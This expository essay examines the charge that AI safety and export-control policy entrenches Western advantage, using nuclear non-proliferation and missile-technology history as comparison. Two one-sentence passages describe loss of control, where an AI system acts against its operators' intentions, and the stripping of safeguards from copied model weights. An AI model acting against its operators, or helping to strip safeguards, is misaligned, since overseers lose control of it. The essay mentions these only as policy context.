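# The "technological apartheid" critique: does AI safety policy serve Western strategic advantage?

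## What is restricted, and what the charge of apartheid means

Technological apartheid is the charge that a few countries reserve an advanced technology for themselves through rules that exclude others for what they are rather than what they do. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) policy make this kind of charge, usually without using the phrase, against refusing to sell the best chips abroad, keeping trained models secret, and letting only certain people use them. Governments and companies defend these measures on grounds of safety or security, arguing that some AI systems could do so much harm that few should hold them, at least for a time. Much of the argument depends on what exactly they withhold, since "access to AI" can mean anything from owning a chip factory to having a chatbot account.

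### From chips to access

The dispute mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A country must go through a series of steps to obtain or use one, and another party can block it at nearly every step.

The restrictions start with the specialised chips that supply most of the computing power ("compute") for frontier models, which need a great deal of it. The American company Nvidia designs the best known of these chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and Dutch and Japanese firms supply essential machines to the factories. So few firms can do each of these jobs that a government with authority over one of them can cut off buyers far beyond its borders. It does so through export controls, laws that require government permission before goods, software or knowledge can reach foreigners. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining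 chip* (2026), a comment from the London institute of international affairs, traces the American controls to the assumption that chips are a "chokepoint", meaning that whoever has the best ones advances faster, so withholding them keeps a rival behind. The comment disputes that chips will remain a chokepoint.

Developers install chips by the thousand in data centres. A country with no large data centre of its own can get around the shortage of chips by renting time from a foreign cloud company, but the company can refuse to serve it, and the company's government can order it to refuse. Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يُسرّع وتيرة اتساع الفجوة الرقمية*, an Arabic newspaper article on AI and the digital divide, cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 for more than 5,000 data centres in the United States, over ten times as many as in any other country. It also cites World Bank data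 that give the United States about 87 per cent of the world's exports of cloud computing and data storage services in 2023. These figures suggest that a foreign customer will probably rent from the United States, but they are only rough guides to AI compute, because many data centres never train a frontier model and export shares leave out what a country like China builds for its own use.

The next stage is training, in which the developer runs very large amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Other countries can hardly forbid this directly, so they restrict access to the chips and cloud computing it needs. A government can also regulate training at home, and Chatham House suggests compute thresholds, which are limits that apply above a certain amount of computing power. Developers can get around such restrictions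 through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. This saves them part of the work that the stronger model's owner has already paid for, and the owner can prevent it only by monitoring what customers do.

Training an AI model produces a set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. *No longer a fable, not a myth either*, an opinion article from the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, lists what a recipient can do with copied weights: run the model without the provider, remove its safeguards, retrain it, transfer its abilities into smaller models, or build it into a military or surveillance system. Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. The developer decides whether to release the weights, or a state does if it requires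 an export licence. Releasing them is practically irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

Most users never get a model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a model that runs on the provider's machines, and the provider can monitor, limit or end that traffic. For that reason, according to TRT World, this kind of access long escaped much scrutiny. But in June 2026 an American order barred foreigners from two models of the US developer Anthropic. In *AI's new gatekeepers*, Li (2026) reports that governments increasingly want a say in when frontier systems are released, who may use them and which capabilities stay restricted. Chatham House recommends that the United States and its partners even control which queries a user may run and at what scale.

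Some steps matter more than others to those outside. A country that cannot buy chips may still use other people's models. A country that loses online access, and has neither chips nor models of its own, can use only open-weight models, and it needs compute even to run those. This is why TRT World treats compute as the hard constraint on the national AI programmes under way in Türkiye, India, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere. A country with its own local-language model still depends on others if they own the machines it runs on.

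### What "AI safety" covers

The term "AI safety" covers several kinds of work. Much of it is research, either on misuse, such as a person using a model to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, or on loss of control, where a system acts against the intentions of the people who run it. Some governments have set up institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to test frontier models for these dangers. There are also proposals to limit who may build or use frontier models, through licences, compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers or release only to chosen users. Companies impose some of these limits voluntarily. According to TRT World, Anthropic restricted its Mythos 5 model to a trusted set of users because of its capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology.

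The charge of exclusion applies mainly to this last kind of proposal. A published method for detecting deception by a model excludes nobody. A testing institute doesn't exclude anyone either, but someone has to choose which harms it tests for, and that choice draws a milder complaint. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, argue that international AI governance builds in the assumptions of the better-resourced Global North and must adapt to the range of harms AI causes worldwide. Its counterpart, the Global South, refers to the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America as a political group.

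It is not clear that chip controls are safety policy. Chatham House describes them in terms of rivalry. It says that current American policy aims to slow Chinese AI and gain time for the United States, and that President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which President Trump scrapped in May 2025, was an attempt to preserve a first-mover advantage. But some people who worry mainly about misuse or loss of control support the same controls, and a buyer who cannot get a licence has little reason to care which worry led to the refusal. Critics can fairly include chip controls in the charge of apartheid, as long as they do not attribute the motives of trade officials to safety researchers.

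### The history of the phrase

The phrase "technological apartheid" predates the dispute over AI and is rare within it. Daniela Hart used it in 2000 in the title of an article on computers in Brazilian favelas. An undated lecture slide, *What is the 'digital divide'?*, uses it as another name for the digital divide. The slide is probably from about the same time, since it puts the share of the world's population online at less than 6 per cent. Earlier uses may well exist. In both sources, the phrase refers to a lack of technology, such as computers in the favelas, rather than a legal ban on it.

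The term has a harsher sense, the deliberate denial of technology, in an early 2005 headline about Iran's nuclear programme, "Iranians Opposed To Technological Apartheid In Nuclear Issue". In India, the former foreign minister Jaswant Singh spoke of "nuclear apartheid", as *India and the Multilateral Export Control Regimes (MECRs)* notes, and the magazine Swarajya called the denial of missile technology a "systematic apartheid against India". Writers on development and the internet used similar terms. Nederveen Pieterse (2010), in *Digital Capitalism and Development*, lists "cyber apartheid" with "digital divide" among the ideas behind technology aid, and Wilson (2013) titled a column in the South African outlet TechCentral *Digital apartheid*.

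The exact phrase rarely appears in writing about AI. The one clear case is *The Algorithm is the Latest Border*, a Substack essay by hamzaegal1 that refers to events of August 2026. The essayist, a British Kenyan standing for the Green Party of England and Wales, uses the phrase for something more specific than unequal access: "the systematic separation of people according to their relationship to it". The division is between those who design, own, regulate and profit from AI and those who mine its raw materials, generate its data and increasingly live under its decisions. The essay's complaint is about ownership and power rather than safety policy, so even it does not claim that AI safety serves Western advantage.

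Sources that come closer to that charge use other terms. Takshashila (2026), an Indian think tank, writes of technology denial and a "denial war" between the United States and China in AI and semiconductors, and sets out options for both the country imposing the denial and its target. TRT World refers to "have-not" countries. E-International Relations' *Tech Imperialism Reloaded* (2025) uses "AI colonialism", which refers more to poorly paid data work and mining than to rules about access. Most people who make the argument don't use the word "apartheid", so it would be wrong to attribute it to them.

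### What the word adds, and what is wrong with it

Inequality can arise without anyone choosing it. A country may lack data centres because it is poor or because its electricity keeps failing. Apartheid was a deliberate policy under which the South African state, from 1948 until the early 1990s, classified people by race and set by law where they could live, what work they could do and whether they could vote. The people who wrote those laws belonged to the group that benefited from them. Rennie Naidoo, in Wits University's *Could AI create a new form of inequality in South Africa?* (2026), adds that the system shaped who was "recognised as fully human".

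Calling a technology gap "apartheid" implies that the favoured side created it by rule, which can be checked. A rough test is whether the excluded country could pay. A country that cannot afford the chips faces inequality, but the charge of apartheid has some basis if the country has the money and the supplier's government refuses the licence. TRT World expects such refusals at the top of the market, where some capabilities may stay out of reach "even to paying customers".

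Restrictions also differ in whether they are based on status (nationality or alliance) or conduct (behaviour or failure to meet safeguards). A rule that denies chips to any data centre without adequate security is conduct-based, even if most of the data centres it excludes are in poor countries. Strictly speaking, the charge of apartheid fits only status-based restrictions. But a government may cite a state's conduct as its reason for excluding everyone who lives there, and such a rule is hard to classify as either.

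The objections to the comparison are serious. International law defines apartheid as a crime consisting of inhumane acts that serve one racial group's domination of another, and failing to get an export licence is much less serious. The South African government also ruled the people it excluded, whereas the United States does not rule Indonesia, and it is far from obvious that a state owes foreigners its most advanced products. The excluded countries are not all weak, either. China, the main target of the chip controls, has some of the largest cloud companies in the world. An excluded state can also gain admission by signing an agreement, which black South Africans could not do. *India joins global apartheid* (2005), an editorial in Bangladesh's Daily Star, complained that India had condemned "atomic apartheid" for decades and then joined it through an agreement with Washington.

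hamzaegal1 grants part of this, and says outright that the histories are not identical. Scholars of what they call "global apartheid" concede less. On their view, borders and citizenship now do across the world much of what race law did inside South Africa. The comparison seems fair as regards exclusion by rule and poor as regards race and personhood. One can take the charge seriously and still dislike the word.

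### Intent, effect and injustice

The charge of apartheid tends to combine three claims that need different evidence. The claim about intent is that safety policy exists to preserve Western advantage. The claim about effect is that it does preserve that advantage, whether or not anyone intended it to. The claim about injustice is that this wrongs the people left out.

Evidence of intent includes what the drafters of a rule wrote and said, who pressed for it, and whether its design makes sense if danger was the only concern. The Chatham House account supports a claim of intent about American chip controls, since it identifies the American lead as their purpose. But it is an outside analyst's description, it concerns rivalry with China far more than the position of poor countries, and it does not address why anyone studies loss of control.

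Anyone who argues from a rule's effect has to show that the gap would have been smaller without the rule, and preferably by how much. This is difficult. An 87 per cent share of cloud exports shows concentration, but a country could reach that share through early investment, cheap capital and a large home market, without restricting anybody.

Judging a policy unjust because of its intent or effect also requires a moral premise about what those who hold a dangerous technology owe to those who do not. An unequal effect may be defensible if the danger is real and a less exclusive rule would not contain it. It may also be unjust even if nobody planned it, and the argument of Anthony and colleagues does not depend on bad intent, since people can build their own assumptions into a rule without noticing. TRT World argues that access will increasingly follow geopolitical alignment, which is a claim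 about effect, but grants that the national security concern is real. Someone else might accept the claims about both intent and effect and still deny the injustice, on the ground that the world is safer with an American lead.

There are four positions on these claims. Critics argue that restrictions on advanced AI entrench the countries that already have it, and that safety research focuses first on the concerns of rich countries. Defenders of concentration argue that only a few actors should control the most dangerous systems, at least until people know how to make them safe. Advocates of openness would let AI spread widely and concentrate on defending against its misuse. The fourth position is benefit sharing, in which countries agree to safeguards in exchange for access, resources or income from those that develop frontier AI.

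## The nuclear treaty and technology denial: where the charge comes from

The apartheid charge against AI policy comes from an older dispute over nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers and bars every other member from having nuclear weapons. Almost every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Indian leaders called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid", and critics in India and elsewhere have made a similar complaint about restrictions on rockets and computers.

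### What the treaty exchanges

Article I bars the five nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping any non-nuclear state make or acquire them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. These states must also accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use.

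In return, Article IV gives every member a right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for this purpose. However, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) points out that the treaty doesn't oblige anyone to transfer technology, and that states should pass on sensitive nuclear technology only if the recipient has effective safeguards.

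Article VI commits all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice read this duty more strictly, holding unanimously that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so. China was the last of the five, with its first test in October 1964. India missed the cutoff because it held its first test in 1974. The date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no other state could qualify, either by testing a device quickly or through later good conduct.

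The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend it. Until then, the states without nuclear weapons could threaten to let the treaty lapse if the five nuclear-weapon states did not disarm. In 1995 they gave up that bargaining power by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. The conference also adopted disarmament goals but did not make the extension depend on them.

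According to IDSA's *NPT@50*, a retrospective from an Indian defence institute, Indian diplomats in the early 1960s sought a single agreement covering nuclear tests, the production of weapons material and delivery systems, and the reduction of stockpiles to zero. The 1968 treaty did not stop existing arsenals from growing, and India refused to sign it.

### Singh's argument

India exploded five nuclear devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in the American journal Foreign Affairs. He did not invent the phrase. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* had applied it that February to American sanctions on Pakistan, and Minaret of Freedom Institute (1998) published a similar complaint that summer about a world of "nuclear Brahmins". But Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, built a whole case around it,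 with roughly these premises:

1. All nations' security interests are equal and legitimate. India had therefore always asked for either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone.
2. Nuclear weapons deter attack. The five would not insist on keeping them otherwise, and if deterrence works in the West, Singh asks, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"
3. The five do not mean to disarm. They secured the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995, and in 1996, after more than 2,000 tests, they backed a test ban that in Singh's view merely ratified the status quo. He takes this to have made the weapons legitimate for good in the hands of five countries.
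4. Most of the world has nuclear protection and India had none. Singh counts the Americas, Europe, the former Soviet Union, Japan, South Korea and Australasia as sheltering under somebody's weapons, which leaves out only Africa and southern Asia. India had fought a war with China in 1962 and now had nuclear-armed neighbours on two sides.
5. The rules do not restrain those they favour. China passed nuclear and missile technology to Pakistan, and nobody penalised it.

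Singh concludes that India had to arm itself and was free to do so because it had broken no treaty it had signed. Outside the title, he uses the word "apartheid" only once, for the "differentiated standards of national security" in the fourth premise. He means that some states are held to one standard and the rest to another, and he doesn't mention race.

The argument is strong as a charge of inconsistency but much weaker as a case for building the bomb. A government that calls its own nuclear weapons essential to its safety has little standing to tell India that such weapons would not make it safer. But if equal security entitles India to nuclear weapons, it also entitles Pakistan, which tested its own within weeks of India's tests, and in principle every other state. India's lack of protection was also partly its own choice, because nuclear guarantees mostly go to allies and India had chosen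 not to align with either bloc. Singh replies that India looked for guarantees in the 1960s and found none.

An article in *Himal Southasian* disputes Singh's account of the danger, arguing that India was militarily more secure before the tests than ten years earlier because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. It dismisses the fight against "nuclear apartheid" as an apology for the bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* is closer to Singh. It finds a new consensus among Indian leaders that security required the weapons, so strong that another government might well have tested sooner or later. It also cites the Indian public's desire for international recognition, a motive Singh leaves out, although the last part of his article is headed "Join the Club".

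### Biswas on the race analogy

In *"Nuclear Apartheid" as Political Position* (2001), the political scientist Shampa Biswas takes the complaint seriously as a description of the world, because Western arguments against proliferation have often assumed that only some peoples can be trusted with the bomb. Prasad, Jishnu and Kumar give an example from missile policy in *Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors*. They cite the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson for an American argument that other countries lacked the political maturity to hold missile technology, which they interpret as repeating the old picture of a rational West and an irrational Third World.

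Biswas objects to the Indian government's use of the race analogy because the word "apartheid" presents India as a single people wronged by outsiders. This helped the Hindu nationalist party that led the government rally the nation behind the bomb and draw attention away from the party's exclusion of Muslims from its idea of the nation. The tests also did nothing for other states without nuclear weapons, since they raised India's place in the nuclear hierarchy without changing the hierarchy itself.

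Biswas is not a defender of the NPT, however. In an interview with Jadaliyya about her book *Nuclear Desire* (2014), she calls herself a nuclear abolitionist. According to the summary published by the Rising Powers Initiative, the book argues that well-intentioned efforts against proliferation deflect attention from an unequal order run by powerful states and commercial interests.

Iran's use of the phrase raises the same suspicion. President Ahmadinejad complained in 2005 of "nuclear apartheid" in access to nuclear technology, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is It's Not Fair a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons*. An Iranian ambassador later applied the phrase to an IAEA plan for a nuclear fuel bank, which would offer countries reactor fuel so that they need not enrich their own uranium. A state that mainly wanted electricity might still have feared depending on others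 for fuel, but it would have had less reason to object than one that wanted to keep open the option of a bomb.

One way to judge such a complaint is to ask whether those making it would accept equality if it meant that no country had nuclear weapons. Many governments of the Global South have long said they would. In *The Global South in a changing nuclear order*, Shivani Singh traces their advocacy of disarmament from the 1955 Bandung Conference to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, although she thinks recent abstentions suggest a weaker commitment.

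### The defence of the treaty

Defenders of the NPT can concede that it is unequal and still argue that it benefits the states it bars from having nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

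States without nuclear weapons gain most from one another's restraint. Argentina is safer without a bomb if Brazil has none either, and inspections let each check on the other. Neither could get this assurance by refusing to sign. Graham and Shaw (1998) credit the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 partly to the belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security, though Graham is not neutral, since he led the American effort at the conference. Singh says the extension was forced on the world, but the conference adopted it without a vote. If the treaty served only the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, it would be hard to explain why so many others have stayed in it.

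It is less certain how much of the restraint the treaty caused. *Nuclear Power and Human Security* connects the end of the Brazilian and Argentine programmes with the return of civilian rule, and South Africa's renunciation with the transfer of power to the black majority. Japan and South Korea had American protection. The defence is also weak in India's case. The NPT allowed China to keep its weapons, and Pakistan had never joined, so signing would have bound India without binding either rival.

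### Two refusals: a supercomputer and a rocket engine

The NPT is about weapons, but many grievances are about technology with civilian uses. Supplier states withhold this technology through their own laws or through technology denial regimes, in which suppliers agree to keep a technology from others.

In the 1980s India wanted to buy a supercomputer from the American company Cray for weather forecasting. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* recounts that the Reagan administration argued over the request for years. The Pentagon saw a threat to national security because India had an active nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. By 1987 the Commerce Department was ready to license a mid-powered machine, the XMP-14, although India had asked for a stronger one. India received its Cray, and in 1988 it founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build supercomputers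 at home. The centre's first machine, the PARAM 8000, followed in 1991. The United States had delayed and downgraded the sale, though Indians often describe it as a refusal that backfired. It had similar doubts about selling to friendly countries, and the first Bush administration faced the same question over Brazil and Israel.

The dispute over the rocket engine lasted much longer and concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the Group of Seven (G7) industrial countries negotiated in secret and announced in April 1987. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) describes the MTCR as a voluntary association, with 35 members at the time of publication, that applies common export rules. Its strictest category covers systems able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, and members apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports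 whatever their purpose. A rocket that can launch a satellite can usually carry a warhead, so the rule affects space programmes too.

India needed a cryogenic engine, which burns supercooled liquid fuel, to lift heavy communications satellites into high orbit. Prasad and colleagues describe its attempt to buy one. An American company's offer was too expensive. The Soviet firm Glavkosmos offered two engines and the drawings and materials to build more, and India signed a contract for 2.35 billion rupees in January 1991. The United States objected that the deal violated the MTCR, which neither country had joined, and threatened both with trade penalties. A State Department spokesman said the regime barred the sale regardless of how the engines would be used. Russia, which had inherited the contract and was short of money and influence, gave way. Under a new contract in 1994, India received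 seven finished engines but no technology. It flew the first of them in 2001 but did not successfully fly an engine of its own until 2014, about twenty years after it was refused the technology.

The American suspicion had some basis. India had tested a ballistic missile, Agni, in 1989, and Prasad and colleagues themselves mention an American study that traced significant parts of both Agni and a civilian Indian launcher to technology imported in the 1960s and 1970s, much of it from the United States and West Germany. India's promise of peaceful use therefore offered limited reassurance. But a cryogenic engine is poorly suited to a missile, which has to stand ready, because crews cannot keep its fuel loaded for long. The regime's guidelines also state that they are not meant to impede national space programmes that could not contribute to the delivery of weapons of mass destruction.

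The later record looks more like favour than principle. When Russia objected in 1996 to an American delivery of missiles to Turkey, a NATO ally, the United States cited Turkey's potentially hostile neighbours, though India had such neighbours too. In 1993 Washington insisted that new members of the MTCR give up their offensive missiles, but India joined in 2016 with its missiles intact and with American support, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to a shared concern about China. India had by then adopted the regime's export rules, which helped, but its changed relations with Washington seem to have mattered more.

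It is hard to say how much of the twenty years was due to the refusal. Prasad and colleagues claim only that it contributed to the delay, and India might have needed much of that time even with the Russian drawings. Alberque and Wright conclude that the MTCR can delay a determined state and raise its costs but cannot by itself stop one. They give it some credit for ending Condor II, a joint missile project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq.

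### The complaint at the United Nations

China has since taken a similar complaint to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted the resolutions China submitted on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. They reaffirm that non-proliferation duties should not hamper a state's right to benefit from international cooperation in science and technology, and they object to "undue" restrictions on transfers for peaceful purposes. SIPRI reports that the votes in favour rose from 78 to 94 and then to 105. The resolution of 2 December 2024, which 27 other states co-sponsored, criticises suppliers more sharply than the earlier ones, stating that restrictions are increasing and include unilateral measures that violate international law. But its demands on the regimes are weaker. The 2022 resolution called for them to be open to all states, while the 2024 resolution calls for them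 to be inclusive "in line with their respective mandates". It also encourages states to formulate guiding principles, but does not specify how.

China has an obvious interest here as the main target of the American chip controls, but SIPRI thinks the votes reflect a wider grievance among developing states, which object to national export controls and sanctions perhaps even more than to the regimes. Brazil moved from abstention to support in 2024, even though it was finishing terms as chair of both the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the equivalent arrangement for nuclear exports. Argentina moved from abstention to opposition, and India, which had once complained the loudest, abstained.

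Western governments answer that the regimes' lists and guidelines help every country to trade safely. Some add that nobody has shown that export controls measurably affect development, and cite studies in which countries with such controls take a larger part in high-technology trade. This correlation proves little, because countries with a large high-technology trade have more reason to adopt export controls. Critics have not proved their case either. According to SIPRI, suppliers' controls are only one of many obstacles to technology transfer, and sanctions often matter more. By the end of 2024 the resolutions had done little to change the regimes' work, and China continued to take part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

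### Four questions for any restriction

This history suggests four questions to ask of a rule that withholds a technology:

- Does it exclude by status or by conduct?
- Is there a route to admission?
- Are those who exclude bound too?
- Do the excluded get something in return?

A single rule can mix status and conduct. The NPT's cut-off date depends only on status, because no country can now change whether it had exploded a nuclear device by 1967. The treaty's rules on civilian nuclear technology are mostly based on conduct, since a country that accepts safeguards has a claim to cooperation. In the Cray case, the Pentagon cited both India's weapons programme, which is conduct, and its friendship with Moscow, which is status. Comparing two countries that behave alike but have different allies helps show which reason decides. Turkey and India come close to such a pair, though NATO membership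 brings military commitments that India never made.

Excluding states is much easier to defend if they can see how to gain admission and are able to do it. The NPT offers no way to become a recognised nuclear-weapon state. The MTCR is formally open to new members, but every existing member must consent, and Italy held up India's application over the arrest of two Italian servicemen, a dispute unrelated to missiles. South Korea and India have both joined since 1998 without having to give up their missiles, whereas Washington had earlier pressed South Africa to end its missile programme. Applicants could not tell from these cases what they had to do to join.

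The excluding states accept few limits on themselves. Article VI of the NPT obliges the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by roughly four fifths since the mid-1980s, largely through agreements and decisions by Washington and Moscow, but all five states still have nuclear weapons. The MTCR does not limit its members' own missiles. Britain and the United States both operate the Trident II, which has a range of thousands of kilometres. Alberque and Wright describe this gap as one reason some non-members call the regime a cartel.

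States that promise under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons receive cooperation on nuclear energy and the assurance that their neighbours are keeping the same promise. The IAEA runs a programme to transfer nuclear technology to its members, but developing countries complain that the agency's security work gets more of the money. The MTCR offers non-members no comparable exchange. After others changed the terms of its deal, India accepted seven engines in place of the technology it had contracted for.

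A restriction can be just even if the answers to all four questions are unfavourable. Few people would want to sell nerve gas to a government merely because it had no route to admission. But the more unfavourable the answers, the greater the danger has to be to justify the restriction.

### Where AI differs from nuclear material

A bomb needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which states make in large plants that are difficult to hide. Inspectors can account for the material by the kilogram. A thief can copy model weights without the owner losing anything. Chips are more like nuclear material, since they are physical objects from a handful of firms. But those firms sell them in very large numbers, and The Cairo Review notes that chips reach China through loopholes and that nobody can recall them.

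AI suppliers can also let others use a model online without giving them the weights. The nearest nuclear equivalent is perhaps the protection an ally gets from American weapons it does not control. Online access lets suppliers share a dangerous model more safely than anyone could share a bomb. It also leaves customers dependent on the supplier, which is why the Cairo Review describes it as the most effective chokepoint.

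Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons generally use about 90 per cent, so inspectors can check enrichment levels. No comparable measure separates a model that finds software flaws to repair them from one that finds them to break in, and often the same model can do both. Denying a country AI can therefore deprive it of many harmless uses, such as translation, software engineering and drug development. In this respect, AI is more like the Indian rocket engine than the bomb. Proposals that copy the NPT's exchange of safeguards for peaceful access would need some other dividing line for inspectors to check.

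A bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city, so countries can sensibly be divided into those that have the weapon and those that don't. The AI frontier moves within months, and a country well behind it may still have what the leaders had a year or two earlier. A fixed cutoff like the nuclear treaty's, 1 January 1967, would soon stop dividing countries by any capability that mattered. Controls on AI can preserve a lead only if governments keep revising them, and each time governments must decide again whom to exclude.

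The danger from AI is also less settled than the danger from nuclear weapons. The states that renounced nuclear weapons knew from Hiroshima what those weapons do. Some harms from AI have already happened, but the largest are forecasts, and experts disagree about them. A country that accepts limits on AI would give up benefits it can already see to avoid a catastrophe that may never come. The other party to the bargain might be a company rather than a state, because companies own most frontier models. A treaty like the NPT binds only governments, so a promise like the one in Article I would matter only if those governments could make their companies keep it.

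## The case that restricting advanced AI entrenches the countries that have it

Critics rarely set this argument out in full, but most versions of it come down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will largely decide which countries have economic and military power.
2. Only a few countries have the means to build it.
3. Restrictions in the name of safety or security fall mainly on everyone else.
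4. An early advantage in AI compounds, so whoever is ahead tends to get further ahead.
5. The restrictions therefore turn a lead that might have been temporary into a lasting one.

This is a claim about effect rather than intent. Oddly, some of its best support comes from people who want stricter controls.

### What advanced AI will decide

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the military side of the first premise more strongly than most critics do. By January 2025, DeepSeek had come close to American frontier models in some respects, at lower cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made chip controls more important. He reasoned that even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably put more talent and money into military uses. With its large industrial base, it might then take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for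 everything".

Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, makes the economic case in the university's *The Algorithm Divide* (2026). Countries such as South Korea grew rich by moving from farm goods and raw materials to light manufacturing, then heavier industry, then services. Marwala expects AI to remove these steps one by one. Automated factories make cheap labour less valuable, so companies have less reason to produce in Bangladesh or Vietnam. 3D printing shifts the value of a manufactured product from its assembly to its design file. Call centres, data entry and transcription, which gave India, the Philippines and Kenya their start in service exports, are routine work that AI can take over early. If he is right, a country without AI would miss out on a new industry and also lose its route out of poverty.

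Both forecasts may overstate how much AI will determine which countries prosper. The Cairo Review, which sympathises with the critics, concedes that prosperity depends mainly on the quality of a country's own institutions, and that access to AI is worth most to countries able to use it well. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) reports that roughly 600 million Africans had no electricity in 2022. American rules did not cause this, and a frontier model would do little for these people until they have power. But most of the critics' case holds even if AI matters only as much as cheap shipping did, because being shut out of it would still be a serious loss for a country with the institutions to use it.

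### Who can build it

The economics of AI help explain why so few countries can build it. A developer has to spend enormous sums before it has any users. According to the Cairo Review, GPT-4, a 2023 model from the American company OpenAI, cost more than $100 million in total, and costs could pass $1 billion by 2027. Once the model exists, answering one more request costs almost nothing, so the average cost falls as users are added and the largest provider can undercut the others. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when a single supplier would serve it most cheaply. The Cairo Review predicts a natural monopoly for the largest models, while the market for smaller ones stays more competitive.

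DeepSeek seems to contradict this. Effoduh and colleagues cite its claim to have trained a model for about $6 million, against a reported $80 million for one by the American company Meta. The $6 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier research, but it still suggests the cost of entry can fall. More recently, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose published test results approach those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to aicentral's *China Plants The Flag*.

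Both companies are Chinese, however. *How Waico is democratising AI* (2026), an opinion article in South Africa's *Mail & Guardian*, complains that two countries, one of which is presumably China, have about 90 per cent of the world's specialised AI data-centre capacity. The premise therefore supports a Chinese complaint much less well than a South African one.

### Who bears the restrictions

The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to all but 18 countries, is the critics' best example of a broad restriction. *In the face of Washington's tech shenanigans*, published in India's World, points out that the rule put India in a second tier, subject to quotas and licences, even though India was becoming a closer partner of the United States. Washington withdrew the rule before it took effect, but the article predicts that similar controls will return in other forms.

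According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Export Controls*, the four older international control regimes are meant to apply to goods and technologies regardless of country, but the United States has recently promoted arrangements that keep technology within a chosen group. One example is AUKUS, its security agreement with Australia and Britain. The Cairo Review notes that companies restrict access further because they tend to refuse more customers than the law requires.

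Safety rules can exclude people without mentioning nationality. A company in Nairobi may have a safe product but lack the lawyers and test results to prove it to a European regulator. Marwala warns that well-intentioned safety regulation could become a non-tariff barrier, an obstacle to trade other than a tax on imports. He does not ask for weaker rules, and help with compliance would address much of his concern.

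The third premise conflates safety rules with chip controls, which are mainly about rivalry with China. Rules that address misuse or loss of control, such as training licences, would bind American developers first, because they train most frontier models. The premise fits chip controls and limits on foreign users, such as the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models, much better than it fits safety regulation in general.

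### Whether a lead grows by itself

There are several reasons to expect an early lead in AI to grow. More users give a developer more data, which it can use to build a better model and attract more users. The developer can spend those users' payments on more compute. A strong model can also produce training material for the next one. Amodei adds that AI systems can eventually help researchers make smarter AI systems, which would speed up the leader's progress most. All of this could happen without export controls.

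The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the American export controls on chips, expects them to make the American lead in hardware "clear and compounding" some years after they began. The controls bar exports of chips above a performance level set in 2023. Each new generation of chips exceeds that level by more, while the chips that Chinese companies stockpiled grow old and need replacing.

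Countries that are behind also benefit from the leader's work, though. They can distil its models, read its published research and build on open weights, so its lead is not certain to grow by itself. Even Anthropic thinks the United States could lose its lead, and writes in its policy page on AI leadership in 2028 that the present task is largely to avoid squandering the advantage by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

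### From a temporary lead to a lasting one

Amodei's essay comes close to the critics' conclusion. If China cannot get millions of chips, he writes, the world will be "unipolar" at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful models. He is unsure whether this would last, but thinks "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He also says the aim is to prevent military dominance, and that everyone should benefit from AI in science and medicine. 404 Media objects that he leaves people a choice between an all-powerful American AI and an all-powerful Chinese one. In either case, Brazil or India would use AI on someone else's terms.

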